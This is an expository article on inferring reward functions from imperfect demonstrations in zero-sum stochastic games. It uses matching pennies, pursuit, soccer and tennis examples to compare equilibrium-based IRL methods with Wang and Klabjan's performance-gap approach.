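# Inferring rewards in zero-sum stochastic games from imperfect demonstrations

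## What is inferred, and from what kind of evidence?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone is trying to achieve, from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Most work on IRL concerns a single decision-maker. A zero-sum stochastic game has two, with exactly opposed interests, who meet over many steps, such as a pursuer and an evader or the two sides in a sport. The observer knows how the players' moves change the situation and has a record of those moves, but does not know what the players were competing for. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which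 the players also make mistakes and the observer knows that they do.

### One decision-maker

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches a system under optimal control can recover its cost function. Economists in the 1970s also tried to determine utility functions from observations, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The term "inverse reinforcement learning" and the machine-learning version of the problem go back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*.

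Russell hoped to model human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward down in advance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also offers a practical reason to infer the reward instead of copying the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, but the reward usually still applies and can be used to compute a new policy. In the best-known early application, engineers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used the inferred reward to train a real helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

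A Markov decision process, the usual model of a single decision-maker, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of $R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2R(s_2)+\dots$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. In the inverse problem, the observer knows every part of the process except $R$ and infers $R$ from demonstrations, which are recorded states and actions of a person or machine. The literature calls this person or machine the expert, regardless of skill.

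Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated the problem mathematically in an early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the expert was optimal and characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Later authors call such a collection the feasible reward set, meaning every reward consistent with the demonstrations under a stated assumption about how the expert behaves.

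Many different rewards can explain the same expert behaviour. Suppose every state has the same reward $c$. Then every policy has a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so whatever the expert did was optimal. The all-zero reward is the simplest case. More data would not help, because a constant reward fits the expert's complete policy just as well as it fits a sample from it. Ruling out constant rewards does not help much either. Cao and colleagues point out that once the observer has found the one action that the expert always takes in each state, a reward that is positive for that action and zero for all others also fits the behaviour perfectly. Such a reward is useless for explaining the behaviour's purpose.

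Ng and Russell responded by choosing the feasible reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from alternative policies. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds it efficiently. They offered this choice as a heuristic, and nothing in the demonstrations shows that the true reward makes the expert's choices look as decisive as possible. Every IRL method has to adopt some such preference, because excluding constant rewards still leaves other ambiguities, including the scale of the reward.

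### Adding an opponent

A zero-sum stochastic game, or zero-sum Markov game, extends the Markov decision process to two players. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states;
- a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$, which give the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the maximising player takes action $a$ and the minimising player takes action $b$;
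- a reward $R$, which the maximising player receives and the minimising player pays;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

Wang and Klabjan let the reward depend on the state alone. Other work, including *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), lets it depend on the two players' actions as well. The payoffs don't have to cancel exactly, because a game whose two payoffs always add up to some other constant is equivalent to a zero-sum game (*Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement*, 2016). For example, two firms that divide a market of fixed size are playing such a game.

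The maximising player's policy is $f$ and the minimising player's is $g$. Both may randomise, and both depend only on the current state. The value of the pair is the expected discounted reward that the maximising player collects,

$$v(f,g;R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tR(s_t)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over the starting state, the players' random choices and the random transitions. The minimising player's value is $-v(f,g;R)$. The notation keeps $R$ in view because in the inverse problem $R$ is the thing that varies.

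Matching pennies is the smallest useful example. Each player shows heads or tails. The maximising player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. There is a single round, so the discount plays no part. If $f$ shows heads with probability $p$ and $g$ shows heads with probability $q$, then

$$v(f,g;R)=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Unlike matching pennies, a pursuit game has a state that the players' moves change. Suppose one predator and one prey are on a five-by-five grid. At each time step, both simultaneously choose to move up, down, left or right, or to stay. The predator's reward is minus the number of grid steps between them. There are 25 × 25 = 625 states, one for each pair of positions. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, if the prey always stays two grid steps away, the predator's discounted return is $-2/(1-0.9)=-20$. A predator that starts on the prey's square and always stays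 with it gets 0, the maximum possible return.

This is a smaller version of the chasing game on which Wang and Klabjan tested their method. Their game has two predators and two prey on the same grid, which gives it 390,625 states and each side 25 combined moves. The reward depends on whichever prey is farther from its nearest predator, so two predators that chase the same prey do badly.

### Equilibrium, game value and Nash gap

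With one decision-maker, "optimal" has an obvious meaning. With two, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, and a definition has to cover both at once. A pair $(f^*,g^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game that amounts to a saddle-point inequality, which must hold for every $f$ and every $g$:

$$v(f^*,g;R)\;\ge\;v(f^*,g^*;R)\;\ge\;v(f,g^*;R).$$

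The maximising player's payoff cannot fall if the minimising player alone abandons $g^*$, and cannot rise if the maximising player alone abandons $f^*$. In matching pennies the equilibrium is $p=q=\tfrac12$, because a player who shows each side half the time gets 0 on average whatever the opponent does. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games in 1953, was the first to prove that zero-sum stochastic games have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state.

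A game may have many equilibria, but in the zero-sum case this does little harm. Murhekar and Sharma (2023), in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision*, give a proof short enough to follow here. Let $(f_1,g_1)$ and $(f_2,g_2)$ both be equilibria and leave $R$ out of the notation. Since neither player can gain by leaving the first pair,

$$v(f_2,g_1)\le v(f_1,g_1)\le v(f_1,g_2).$$

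Since neither can gain by leaving the second,

$$v(f_1,g_2)\le v(f_2,g_2)\le v(f_2,g_1).$$

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same quantity, so all four values are equal. This common value is the game value, $v^*(R)$. A similar argument shows that the crossed pairs, $(f_1,g_2)$ and $(f_2,g_1)$, are also equilibria. An equilibrium policy is therefore good on its own, and the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

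In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium under a candidate reward $R$ has the same value, so the observer can compute any of them to get the benchmark $v^*(R)$. The equilibrium policies may still differ, so the shared value doesn't imply that the players would all act the same way. In general-sum games, where the players' interests may only partly conflict, even the values can differ. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each 4, a hare gives 2 to whoever hunts it, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium worth 4 each, and both hunting hare is an equilibrium worth 2 each. Combining one hunter's choice from the first equilibrium with the other's choice from the second does not give an equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a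 game of this kind to show that observing one equilibrium can leave the rest of the game almost unconstrained.

Real players will usually miss the benchmark. To measure by how much, fix one player's policy and ask how well the other could do against it. A policy that does as well as possible against a given opponent is a best response, and finding one is a single-agent problem. Once $g$ is fixed, the maximising player faces an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities

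$$P^g(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b g(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The Nash gap combines the two best responses:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,g;R)=\max_{f'}v(f',g;R)-\min_{g'}v(f,g';R).$$

The gap $\max_{f'}v(f',g;R)-\min_{g'}v(f,g';R)$ is never negative, and Freihaut and colleagues use the fact that it is zero exactly when $(f,g)$ is an equilibrium. It is the sum of two losses, each measured relative to the game value $v^*(R)$. The minimising player's policy loses $\max_{f'}v(f',g;R)-v^*(R)$ to a best-responding opponent, and the maximising player's policy loses $v^*(R)-\min_{g'}v(f,g';R)$. In matching pennies these losses are $|2q-1|$ and $|2p-1|$ respectively, which is twice the distance between each player's probability of heads and $1/2$.

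### What the observer has and lacks

In the two-player inverse problem the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount, and holds a set of demonstrations

$$\mathcal{D}=\{(s_i,a_i,b_i)\;:\;i=1,\dots,N\},$$

each entry a state together with the actions that the two players took there. Wang and Klabjan do not require the entries to be in order or even to come from the same round of play. They also leave out the state that came next, since the transition probabilities already give its distribution. (Control theorists use the phrase "zero-sum game IRL" for a different problem, in which a learner copies an expert while resisting hostile disturbances, as Xue, Lian and colleagues (2023) do in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games*.)

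The observer is given neither the reward nor the players' full policies. If a state appears in the record of play, the observer can estimate $f(a\mid s)$ as the share of visits on which the maximising player took action $a$. This estimate is unavailable for states that never appear, and even a large record can leave out many states. Wang and Klabjan gave their algorithm 32,000 stretches of play, each ten steps long, for a total of 320,000 entries. The game has 390,625 states, so at least 70,625 had no entry, and a single entry shows only one of 25 possible actions.

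States missing from the demonstrations matter more in a game than with one decision-maker, because an opponent can choose to steer play into them. In a predator-prey game, for example, the quality of the prey's policy depends partly on what the prey would do if cornered. If no predator in the demonstrations ever corners it, the data contain no evidence of that behavior, but the Nash gap still depends on it.

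As before, a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. If the reward is $c$ in every state, every pair of policies has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so both halves of the saddle-point inequality hold with equality and every pair is an equilibrium, including one in which a predator runs away from its prey. Rewarding players for their recorded actions also still works. Suppose each player always takes the same action in a given state, and the maximising player gains 1 when it takes its recorded action and loses 1 when the minimising player takes its own. Neither player can then gain by deviating, so the recorded play is an equilibrium under a reward that has nothing to do with pursuit or coins.

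The scale of the reward causes a further problem when players make mistakes. Dividing the reward by ten divides the Nash gap by ten without changing anyone's preferences. An observer who chooses the reward that minimizes this gap will therefore shrink the reward towards zero, where the gap is zero whatever the players do, unless some outside restriction prevents it.

When researchers know the true reward in an experiment, Arora and Doshi recommend evaluating single-agent IRL by computing a policy from the inferred reward and measuring how much it loses under the true one. They advise against comparing the two reward functions number by number, because an inferred reward can differ from the true one only in scale and lead to identical behaviour, or match it nearly everywhere and lead to very different behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi extend this policy-based test to games by measuring how much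 any player could gain, under the true reward, by deviating from the recovered policies.

### What counts as a mistake

With one decision-maker, a policy is suboptimal if it collects less than the maximum reward. In a game, that definition is incomplete because the reward also depends on the opponent. The table uses matching pennies to show how much the possible measures of suboptimality can differ. "Best reply" is the most that anyone could win against this $g$, and "guarantee" is what $f$ would get against the opponent who exploits it best.

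| $f$ shows heads | $g$ shows heads | $f$ wins on average | Best reply | Guarantee | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.16 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 70% | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 | 1.4 |

A player with the same 70% bias breaks even, wins or loses depending on the opponent. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, the bias does not change the expected payoff, so it cannot be detected from the results of such a match. The player in the fourth row follows the equilibrium policy exactly and misses the 0.4 that a less cautious player would have won. The player in the last row always shows heads, which is the best response to a biased opponent but also the most exploitable policy in the table.

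Calling players "suboptimal" can mean that they failed to exploit each other, or that a stronger opponent could have exploited them. The Nash gap measures the second. It is the natural measure for someone who wants to use the inferred reward against new opponents, but it poorly describes a player who has correctly judged a familiar one. Wang and Klabjan mean the second kind of failure. They doubt that anyone playing Go, or most sports, has found an equilibrium policy, and assume only that the experts perform decently, close to equilibrium standard but somewhat short of it.

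The size of the shortfall depends on $R$, which the observer does not know. A prey that keeps returning to one cell in the middle of the grid plays badly if its reward is distance from the predator, but it may be playing well if that cell has a reward of its own. An observer can nearly always explain an apparent mistake as an unusual goal, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to tell which it was. Any inference therefore has to assume that the players make no errors, that the total reward they lose through errors is below some bound, or that they make errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose a little.

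## Why is it fragile to assume that the players are optimal?

The simplest assumption is that the players make no errors, so the demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium under the unknown reward. According to Wang and Klabjan, every earlier IRL method for competitive games relied on this assumption. It makes the observer's work much easier by removing the need to solve a game. But equilibrium players often have to randomise in exact proportions. If the demonstrated proportions are slightly wrong and the observer treats them as correct, the observer infers a different reward and cannot detect the error from the calculation.

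### How equilibrium play splits the problem in two

*Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems* (Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues, 2012) extended Ng and Russell's single-agent method to several players. It assumed that the players are rational and play a Nash equilibrium, and that the observer knows their policies. It showed that the observer can then solve for each player's reward independently, with almost the same formulation as for a single decision-maker.

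To see why, let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards if both players keep to their observed policies. Let

$$Q(s,a,b)=R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

be the expected reward if they first take actions $a$ and $b$ and then return to those policies. The argument has four steps.

1. Hold the minimising player's policy $g$ fixed at what the demonstrations show. As in the calculation of a best response, this leaves the maximising player with a single-agent problem.
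2. At an equilibrium, $f$ is optimal in that process, so no single action beats it: $\sum_b g(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)\le V(s)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$.
3. Write both sides in terms of the unknown reward. Since the observer has both policies, they can compute the matrix $G$ of probabilities of moving from each state to every other. Then $V=(I-\gamma G)^{-1}\bar R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar R$ lists the average reward in each state under the observed policies. Both $V$ and $Q$ are therefore linear in $R$, and every condition from step 2 is a linear inequality.
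4. Swap the players. Holding $f$ fixed gives $\sum_a f(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)\ge V(s)$ for every state $s$ and action $b$ of the minimising player.

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, proved that in a zero-sum game a reward satisfies all of these inequalities if and only if the observed policies are an equilibrium under it. In a general-sum game the two players have separate reward functions, and steps 2 and 4 become separate problems. In a zero-sum game both sets of inequalities restrict the same $R$, but each set still comes from a single-agent problem with the other player held fixed. Wang and Klabjan call this decoupling the players.

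Step 1 works for any pair of policies, but step 2 works only if $f$ is a best response to the particular $g$ in the demonstrations, including its mistakes. Suppose the minimising player makes a mistake and $f$ is an equilibrium policy. The maximising player will often fail to take full advantage of the mistake, which violates the inequalities in step 2 even though $f$ is not exploitable. If the maximising player does take full advantage, those inequalities hold but the ones in step 4 fail. Whenever the pair is not an equilibrium, at least one of the two sets of inequalities is false under the true reward, and it may not be the set for the player who made the mistake.

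An observer could apply single-agent IRL to one player and ignore the other's goals. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use an example from finance to explain when this is reasonable. In a market with many traders, individual actions tend to cancel out, so each trader can model the rest as a random process, but when a few large traders dominate, each has to anticipate how the others will respond. They also point out that the observer has to know in advance which kind of equilibrium the players have adopted, because the observer cannot infer it from the recorded actions. Equilibrium play is therefore an assumption that the inference cannot test.

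The inequalities still leave many rewards to choose from, including the zero reward. Reddy and colleagues' choice follows Ng and Russell's preference for decisive-looking behaviour. In the form that Lin, Adams and Beling give, the observer solves the following problem for the maximising player, subject to the inequalities in step 2:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\min_a\Big[V(s)-\sum_b g(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)\Big]-\lambda\lVert R\rVert_1.$$

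The bracket is the margin by which the observed policy beats an alternative action $a$. The last term, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, penalises rewards with many non-zero entries.

This criterion suits players who always take the same action in a given state, but it works poorly when they randomise, as an equilibrium often requires. A player who mixes two actions at equilibrium must find them equally good, since otherwise it would drop the worse one. Each action it uses therefore has a margin of zero, whatever the reward. In matching pennies both players use both of their actions, so every admissible reward has a margin of zero and only the penalty distinguishes them. The optimal solution is then a reward of zero for every outcome.

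### Choosing a reward with a prior

Lin, Beling and Cogill make the choice differently, using a Bayesian method. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards, and updates it using the observed policies. The update needs a likelihood, the probability of seeing those policies if a given reward were the true one. They assume that each reward of interest has a unique equilibrium and that the players follow it, so the likelihood is 1 if the observed pair of policies is the equilibrium under that reward and 0 otherwise.

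With such an all-or-nothing likelihood, updating means deleting every reward that fails the inequalities and keeping the prior's relative weights for the others. Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the vector $r$ lists all the entries of the reward, the most probable reward that survives is the solution of

$$\min_r\;\tfrac12(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)\quad\text{subject to the inequalities in steps 2 and 4.}$$

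This is a convex quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The observer starts from a best guess $\mu$ and moves to the nearest reward that makes the demonstrations an equilibrium. The covariance matrix defines the distance. If two entries of the reward have a strong positive correlation in the prior, raising one without the other counts as a large move.

A best guess of zero is useless here, because the zero reward satisfies every inequality and the programme returns it. The observer needs some substantive idea of what the players want. Lin and colleagues tested how much of an idea is needed, using a small soccer game on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, both players simultaneously move one square up, down, left or right, or stand still. The player with the ball can also shoot from any square, and the chance of scoring depends on that square but not on the opponent's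 position. If both players land on the same square, the ball may change hands. The game has 800 states, because each player can be on any of 20 squares and either player can have the ball.

The observer knows that the players are trying to score somewhere, but not where the goals are or how likely each shot is to succeed. Lin and colleagues supplied three best guesses of increasing quality:

- A weak guess rewards a player for having the ball.
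- A medium guess rewards bringing the ball to the correct end of the field, plus half a point for any shot.
- A strong guess names the actual goal squares, but still gives every shot half a point.

They combined each guess with one of two covariance matrices. One treats all entries of the reward as unrelated. The other links them, based on the knowledge that a shot's success depends only on the shooter's position and that, in a given state, all actions except shooting earn the same reward.

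They tested each inferred reward in play by having a new player compute an equilibrium policy from it and face an opponent who knew the true reward. They also lowered the probability that the ball changed hands when players met, from 0.6 in the demonstrations to 0.4. Each pairing lasted 10,000 rounds. The error column gives the root-mean-square distance between the inferred and true chances of scoring across the field.

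| Best guess | Entries of the reward | Error in scoring chances | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Unrelated | 0.454 | 0.0% |
| Weak | Linked | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| Medium | Unrelated | 0.217 | 37.6% |
| Medium | Linked | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| Strong | Unrelated | 0.206 | 37.6% |
| Strong | Linked | 0.026 | 49.2% |

A player who knew the true reward won 49.95% of the rounds, and one who moved at random won 22.8%. Knowing how the rewards were related mattered far more than guessing their values. A crude guess that included these relationships did better than one that named the goal squares without the relationships. The crude guess without them did worse than random play and never won, probably because a player rewarded for keeping the ball has little reason to shoot.

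The linked priors gave good results, but Lin and colleagues computed the demonstrated policies from the true reward and gave the observer those policies in full for every state, so there were no player mistakes or sampling errors. Even then, some of the reward was hard to recover. When the ball rarely changes hands, a player does better to carry it to the goal than to shoot from a distance. With a 0.2 chance of losing the ball at each encounter, even the hardest run succeeds about 41% of the time, so nobody shoots from a square where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1. The demonstrations then barely restrict the rewards for those shots, and the estimates stay close to the prior.

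### What one biased player does to the estimate

Suppose again that the game is matching pennies, with payoffs of plus and minus 1. Player $g$ plays the equilibrium policy and shows heads half the time, but $f$ shows heads 60% of the time by mistake. The observer knows these proportions exactly but not the payoffs, and assumes that the players are at an equilibrium.

Let $Q_{ij}$ be the maximising player's payoff when it takes action $i$ and the opponent takes action $j$, with 1 for heads and 2 for tails. Since $g$ uses both sides of the coin, they must be equally good for the minimising player, given that $f$ shows heads with probability $p$. That requires

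$$pQ_{11}+(1-p)Q_{21}=pQ_{12}+(1-p)Q_{22},$$

which rearranges to

$$p(Q_{11}-Q_{12})=(1-p)(Q_{22}-Q_{21}).$$

The left bracket is the difference that the minimising player's choice makes when $f$ shows heads, and the right bracket is the difference it makes when $f$ shows tails. In the real game both are 2. With $p=0.6$, though, the observer infers that the difference for tails, $Q_{22}-Q_{21}$, is 1.5 times the difference for heads, $Q_{11}-Q_{12}$.

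The maximising player's mistake affects the estimate of what the *opponent* has at stake. The maximising player's own condition, $Q_{11}+Q_{12}=Q_{21}+Q_{22}$, comes from $g$'s proportions, which are correct. The true payoffs satisfy this condition, so it does not reveal $f$'s bias.

The inferred ratio is $p/(1-p)$, which grows quickly as the bias increases. In the table, "possible loss" is what the biased player would lose per round to an opponent who fully exploited the bias.

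| $f$ shows heads | Inferred ratio of stakes | True ratio | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 1 | 0.8 |

A good prior does not help. Suppose the observer uses Lin and colleagues' method with a best guess that is exactly right, $Q_{11}=Q_{22}=1$ and $Q_{12}=Q_{21}=-1$, and treats the four entries as unrelated. The true payoffs fail the equality above, so their likelihood is zero. The nearest payoffs that satisfy both conditions are 0.77 and −0.77 in the heads row and −1.15 and 1.15 in the tails row, and the ratio between the rows is again 1.5. Making the prior more confident by shrinking all its variances by the same factor does not change the answer.

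If the observer then plays the equilibrium policy under the inferred payoffs, it will show heads 60% of the time, because it chose the payoffs to make that policy optimal. This repeats the demonstrator's mistake, and an alert opponent can win 0.2 per round from it. The observer ends up with the same policy it would have had by copying the demonstrator directly, and the distorted payoffs will also affect any new game to which they are applied.

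The estimate moves even farther from the truth if the opponent notices the bias and exploits it. The minimising player wins when the coins differ, so its best response to 60% heads is to show tails every time. The observer now sees $f$ mixing heads and tails against constant tails. If that is equilibrium play, heads and tails must earn $f$ the same payoff, so $Q_{12}=Q_{22}$. In the real game those payoffs are −1 and 1. Starting from the same correct guess, the method now returns 0 for both, which would mean that the minimising player can guarantee a payoff of 0 by showing tails.

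Single-agent IRL is less sensitive to the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a commuter takes the faster of two roads on nine days out of ten and absent-mindedly takes the slower one on the tenth. An observer can treat the rarer choice as a slip and conclude that the faster road is at least as good as the other. The conclusion would be the same if the slips happened on one day in five. In a game, the observer cannot dismiss the 40% of tails as slips, because an equilibrium player may have good reason to show tails exactly that often. The observer has to infer the payoffs from the proportions, so an error in the proportions leads directly to an error in the estimate.

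This problem also arises, to a lesser degree, with perfect players. Lin and colleagues concede that finitely many actions cannot determine a mixed policy exactly, and suggest that future methods treat policies as hidden quantities to estimate along with the reward. A player who shows heads or tails with equal probability has about a 6% chance of showing one of them at least 60 times in 100 rounds. In matching pennies the standard error of the inferred ratio is roughly $2/\sqrt N$ after $N$ rounds, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 40,000 rounds. A stochastic game needs comparable numbers of visits to every state in which the players randomise, far more than the demonstrations in Wang and Klabjan's chasing game provide.

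Sampling errors shrink as the observer sees more rounds, but a real bias remains, and the observer becomes more confident that the ratio is 1.5.

The quadratic programme has a solution however badly the players play, because its inequalities all compare linear combinations of the unknown rewards with zero, and the zero reward always satisfies them. The observer therefore gets an answer even when very inconsistent play may leave only rewards that are nearly constant or bear little resemblance to the players' goals. Having many states also gives the method more ways to attribute an error to the wrong state. Each $Q$ includes the value of what happens next, so if the stakes at one position look too high, the method can account for them by changing the reward of positions several moves later.

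The equilibrium assumption also requires a lot of computation in large games. In the chasing game, steps 2 and 4 produce 19,531,250 inequalities, and writing them down requires both players' policies in every state. To use Lin and colleagues' method as a baseline, Wang and Klabjan had to replace the exact calculation with neural networks and random samples of the inequalities. This version and a similar adaptation of Reddy and colleagues' method both did poorly, though this may be partly because of the adaptations.

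### How close do experts come to equilibrium?

Wang and Klabjan offer no measurements to support their doubts about equilibrium play in Go and sport. Some supporting measurements come from professional tennis, where the same two players face the same choice many times in a match, have trained for it for most of their lives, and have a lot of money at stake.

*Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 tennis matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. It treated each point as a small game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver simultaneously decides which side to guard more heavily. At equilibrium, the server must be equally likely to win the point with either serve, because if serves to the left won more often, the server should aim left more often.

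As in matching pennies, equal win rates for the *server* show that the *receiver* is guarding the two sides in the right proportions. To check the server's proportions in the same way, the researchers would need to know the chance of winning for each combination of serve and guard, and those chances are the payoffs of the game. An IRL observer doesn't know the payoffs either, but assumes the proportions are right and works out the payoffs from them.

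The men came very close to equilibrium play. Gauriot and colleagues used a test with a random component, which gives a somewhat different p-value each time, so they ran it repeatedly and counted how often the p-value fell below 0.05. It never did for men's first serves and almost never did for their second serves. This supports equilibrium play much more strongly than earlier studies could. The first, by Mark Walker and John Wooders in 2001, had only about 3,000 serves from ten matches, and critics objected that samples of that size could easily miss real departures from equilibrium.

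For women, 45% of the runs fell below the threshold on first serves and 16% on second serves. The departures came from matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half. With higher-ranked receivers, the data were far from rejecting equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men have a stronger incentive to learn, because servers win 64% of points in the men's game and 58% in the women's, and guarding the wrong side may hurt a receiver more when the serve is faster. Amateurs are much farther from equilibrium. When Gauriot and colleagues applied the same test to a well-known 1987 laboratory experiment with students, every run rejected equilibrium, even though the experiment had only 5,250 decisions.

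So skill brings players closer to equilibrium, but the players failed another part of the test. In equilibrium, servers choose each direction independently of the previous one. Both men and women showed detectable patterns from serve to serve, although the patterns were weaker among higher-ranked men. An IRL method whose policies depend only on the current state would miss these patterns unless the state included the last serve.

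Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, included the directions of the last two first serves in the state and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used a volunteer-compiled record of professional matches that distinguishes three directions: left, right and straight at the receiver's body. They modelled the whole service game (the run of points with one server that ends when a player has at least four points and leads by two) rather than treating each point as a separate game. The best choice can depend on recent directions as well as on the score, because a server may be more accurate when repeating a recent serve, or a receiver may be readier for it. The score and recent directions together give 324 states.

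At equilibrium, all three directions must give the server the same chance of winning the service game in each of those states. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the elite players they examined, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They then held the receiver's behaviour fixed, as in step 1 above, and computed the server's best response. They estimated that this response would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. They found significant gains for all 94 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that had enough data.

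The size of these gains needs careful interpretation. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of service games. The calculation also assumes that the receiver does not react. This is reasonable for testing equilibrium, since a receiver could not detect a brief change in a random pattern, but any receiver would soon adjust to predictable serves. Anderson and colleagues therefore advise against adopting the best response. They also computed mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still bring significant gains. Estimation error can also inflate the gains, because optimisation favours serves that happened to do well in the sample. Anderson and colleagues simulated this uncertainty and found that the advantage remained, although their model summarised thousands of possible quantities with 44 parameters per pair of players.

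The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a server may win equally often on the left and on the right over a whole match while one side is better at some scores or after some serves. The test by Anderson and colleagues is more relevant to IRL because the inequalities in steps 2 and 4 have to hold in every state, not just on average.

Outside tennis, the evidence is mixed. Gauriot and colleagues describe a study of 1,417 soccer penalties in which only two of 22 kickers had scoring rates that differed significantly between left and right, where about one would be expected by chance. Anderson and colleagues also read the evidence on penalties as strong support for equilibrium play, but they cite strong evidence against it for pitch locations in baseball and some decisions in American football. An observer also can't count on experts to carry their skill into an unfamiliar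 game. One research team reported that professional soccer players followed equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but another could not replicate the result.

Anderson and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors by fitting several models of how servers choose. In most cases, the best-fitting model described a server who tries to win the current point without considering how the serve will affect later ones. Such servers choose almost optimally given their beliefs about their chances, but they misjudge which serves work against which opponent. These mistakes do not average out, because the server makes them in the same direction match after match. An observer who assumed equilibrium play would attribute them to the reward and conclude that some points were worth more to the players than they are.

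## How can reward be inferred by comparing the players with an equilibrium?

Wang and Klabjan keep the Nash equilibrium as a benchmark but no longer require the players to reach it. For each candidate reward, the observer computes equilibrium policies and measures how much worse the recorded players do than those policies. The observer then adjusts the reward to reduce this shortfall, so a player's mistake counts against a candidate reward without ruling it out.

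### The performance gap

Let $(f^*,g^*)$ be an equilibrium under a candidate reward $R$, and let $f^E$ and $g^E$ be the two experts' policies. The saddle-point inequality holds for every pair of policies, so it holds for these:

$$v(f^*,g^E;R)\;\ge\;v(f^*,g^*;R)\;\ge\;v(f^E,g^*;R).$$

Each half of the inequality has a margin. The minimising expert's margin, $v(f^*,g^E;R)-v(f^*,g^*;R)$, is what that expert loses by playing $g^E$ instead of $g^*$ against an equilibrium opponent. The maximising expert's margin is $v(f^*,g^*;R)-v(f^E,g^*;R)$. Neither can be negative. Wang and Klabjan add the two margins, which cancels the game value in the middle, and look for the reward with the smallest sum:

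$$\min_R\;\Big[v(f^*(R),g^E;R)-v(f^E,g^*(R);R)\Big].$$

The equilibrium policies depend on $R$, so the observer has to solve a new game whenever $R$ changes. Decoupled methods avoid that work by testing each expert against the other's recorded policy. The equilibrium comparison instead tests each expert against a computed equilibrium opponent, so one expert's mistakes do not affect the other's margin.

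A one-round game shows how the comparison works. The maximising player chooses up or down, the minimising player chooses left or right, and the table gives the maximising player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 4 |
| Down | 1 | 0 |

At the equilibrium, the maximiser plays up and the minimiser plays left, giving a value of 2. Suppose the experts are a little careless, so that $f^E$ plays up 90% of the time and $g^E$ plays left 80% of the time. Against an opponent who always plays up, the minimising expert loses $0.8\times2+0.2\times4=2.4$ on average. Against an opponent who always plays left, the maximising expert gets $0.9\times2+0.1\times1=1.9$ on average. The margins are 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5.

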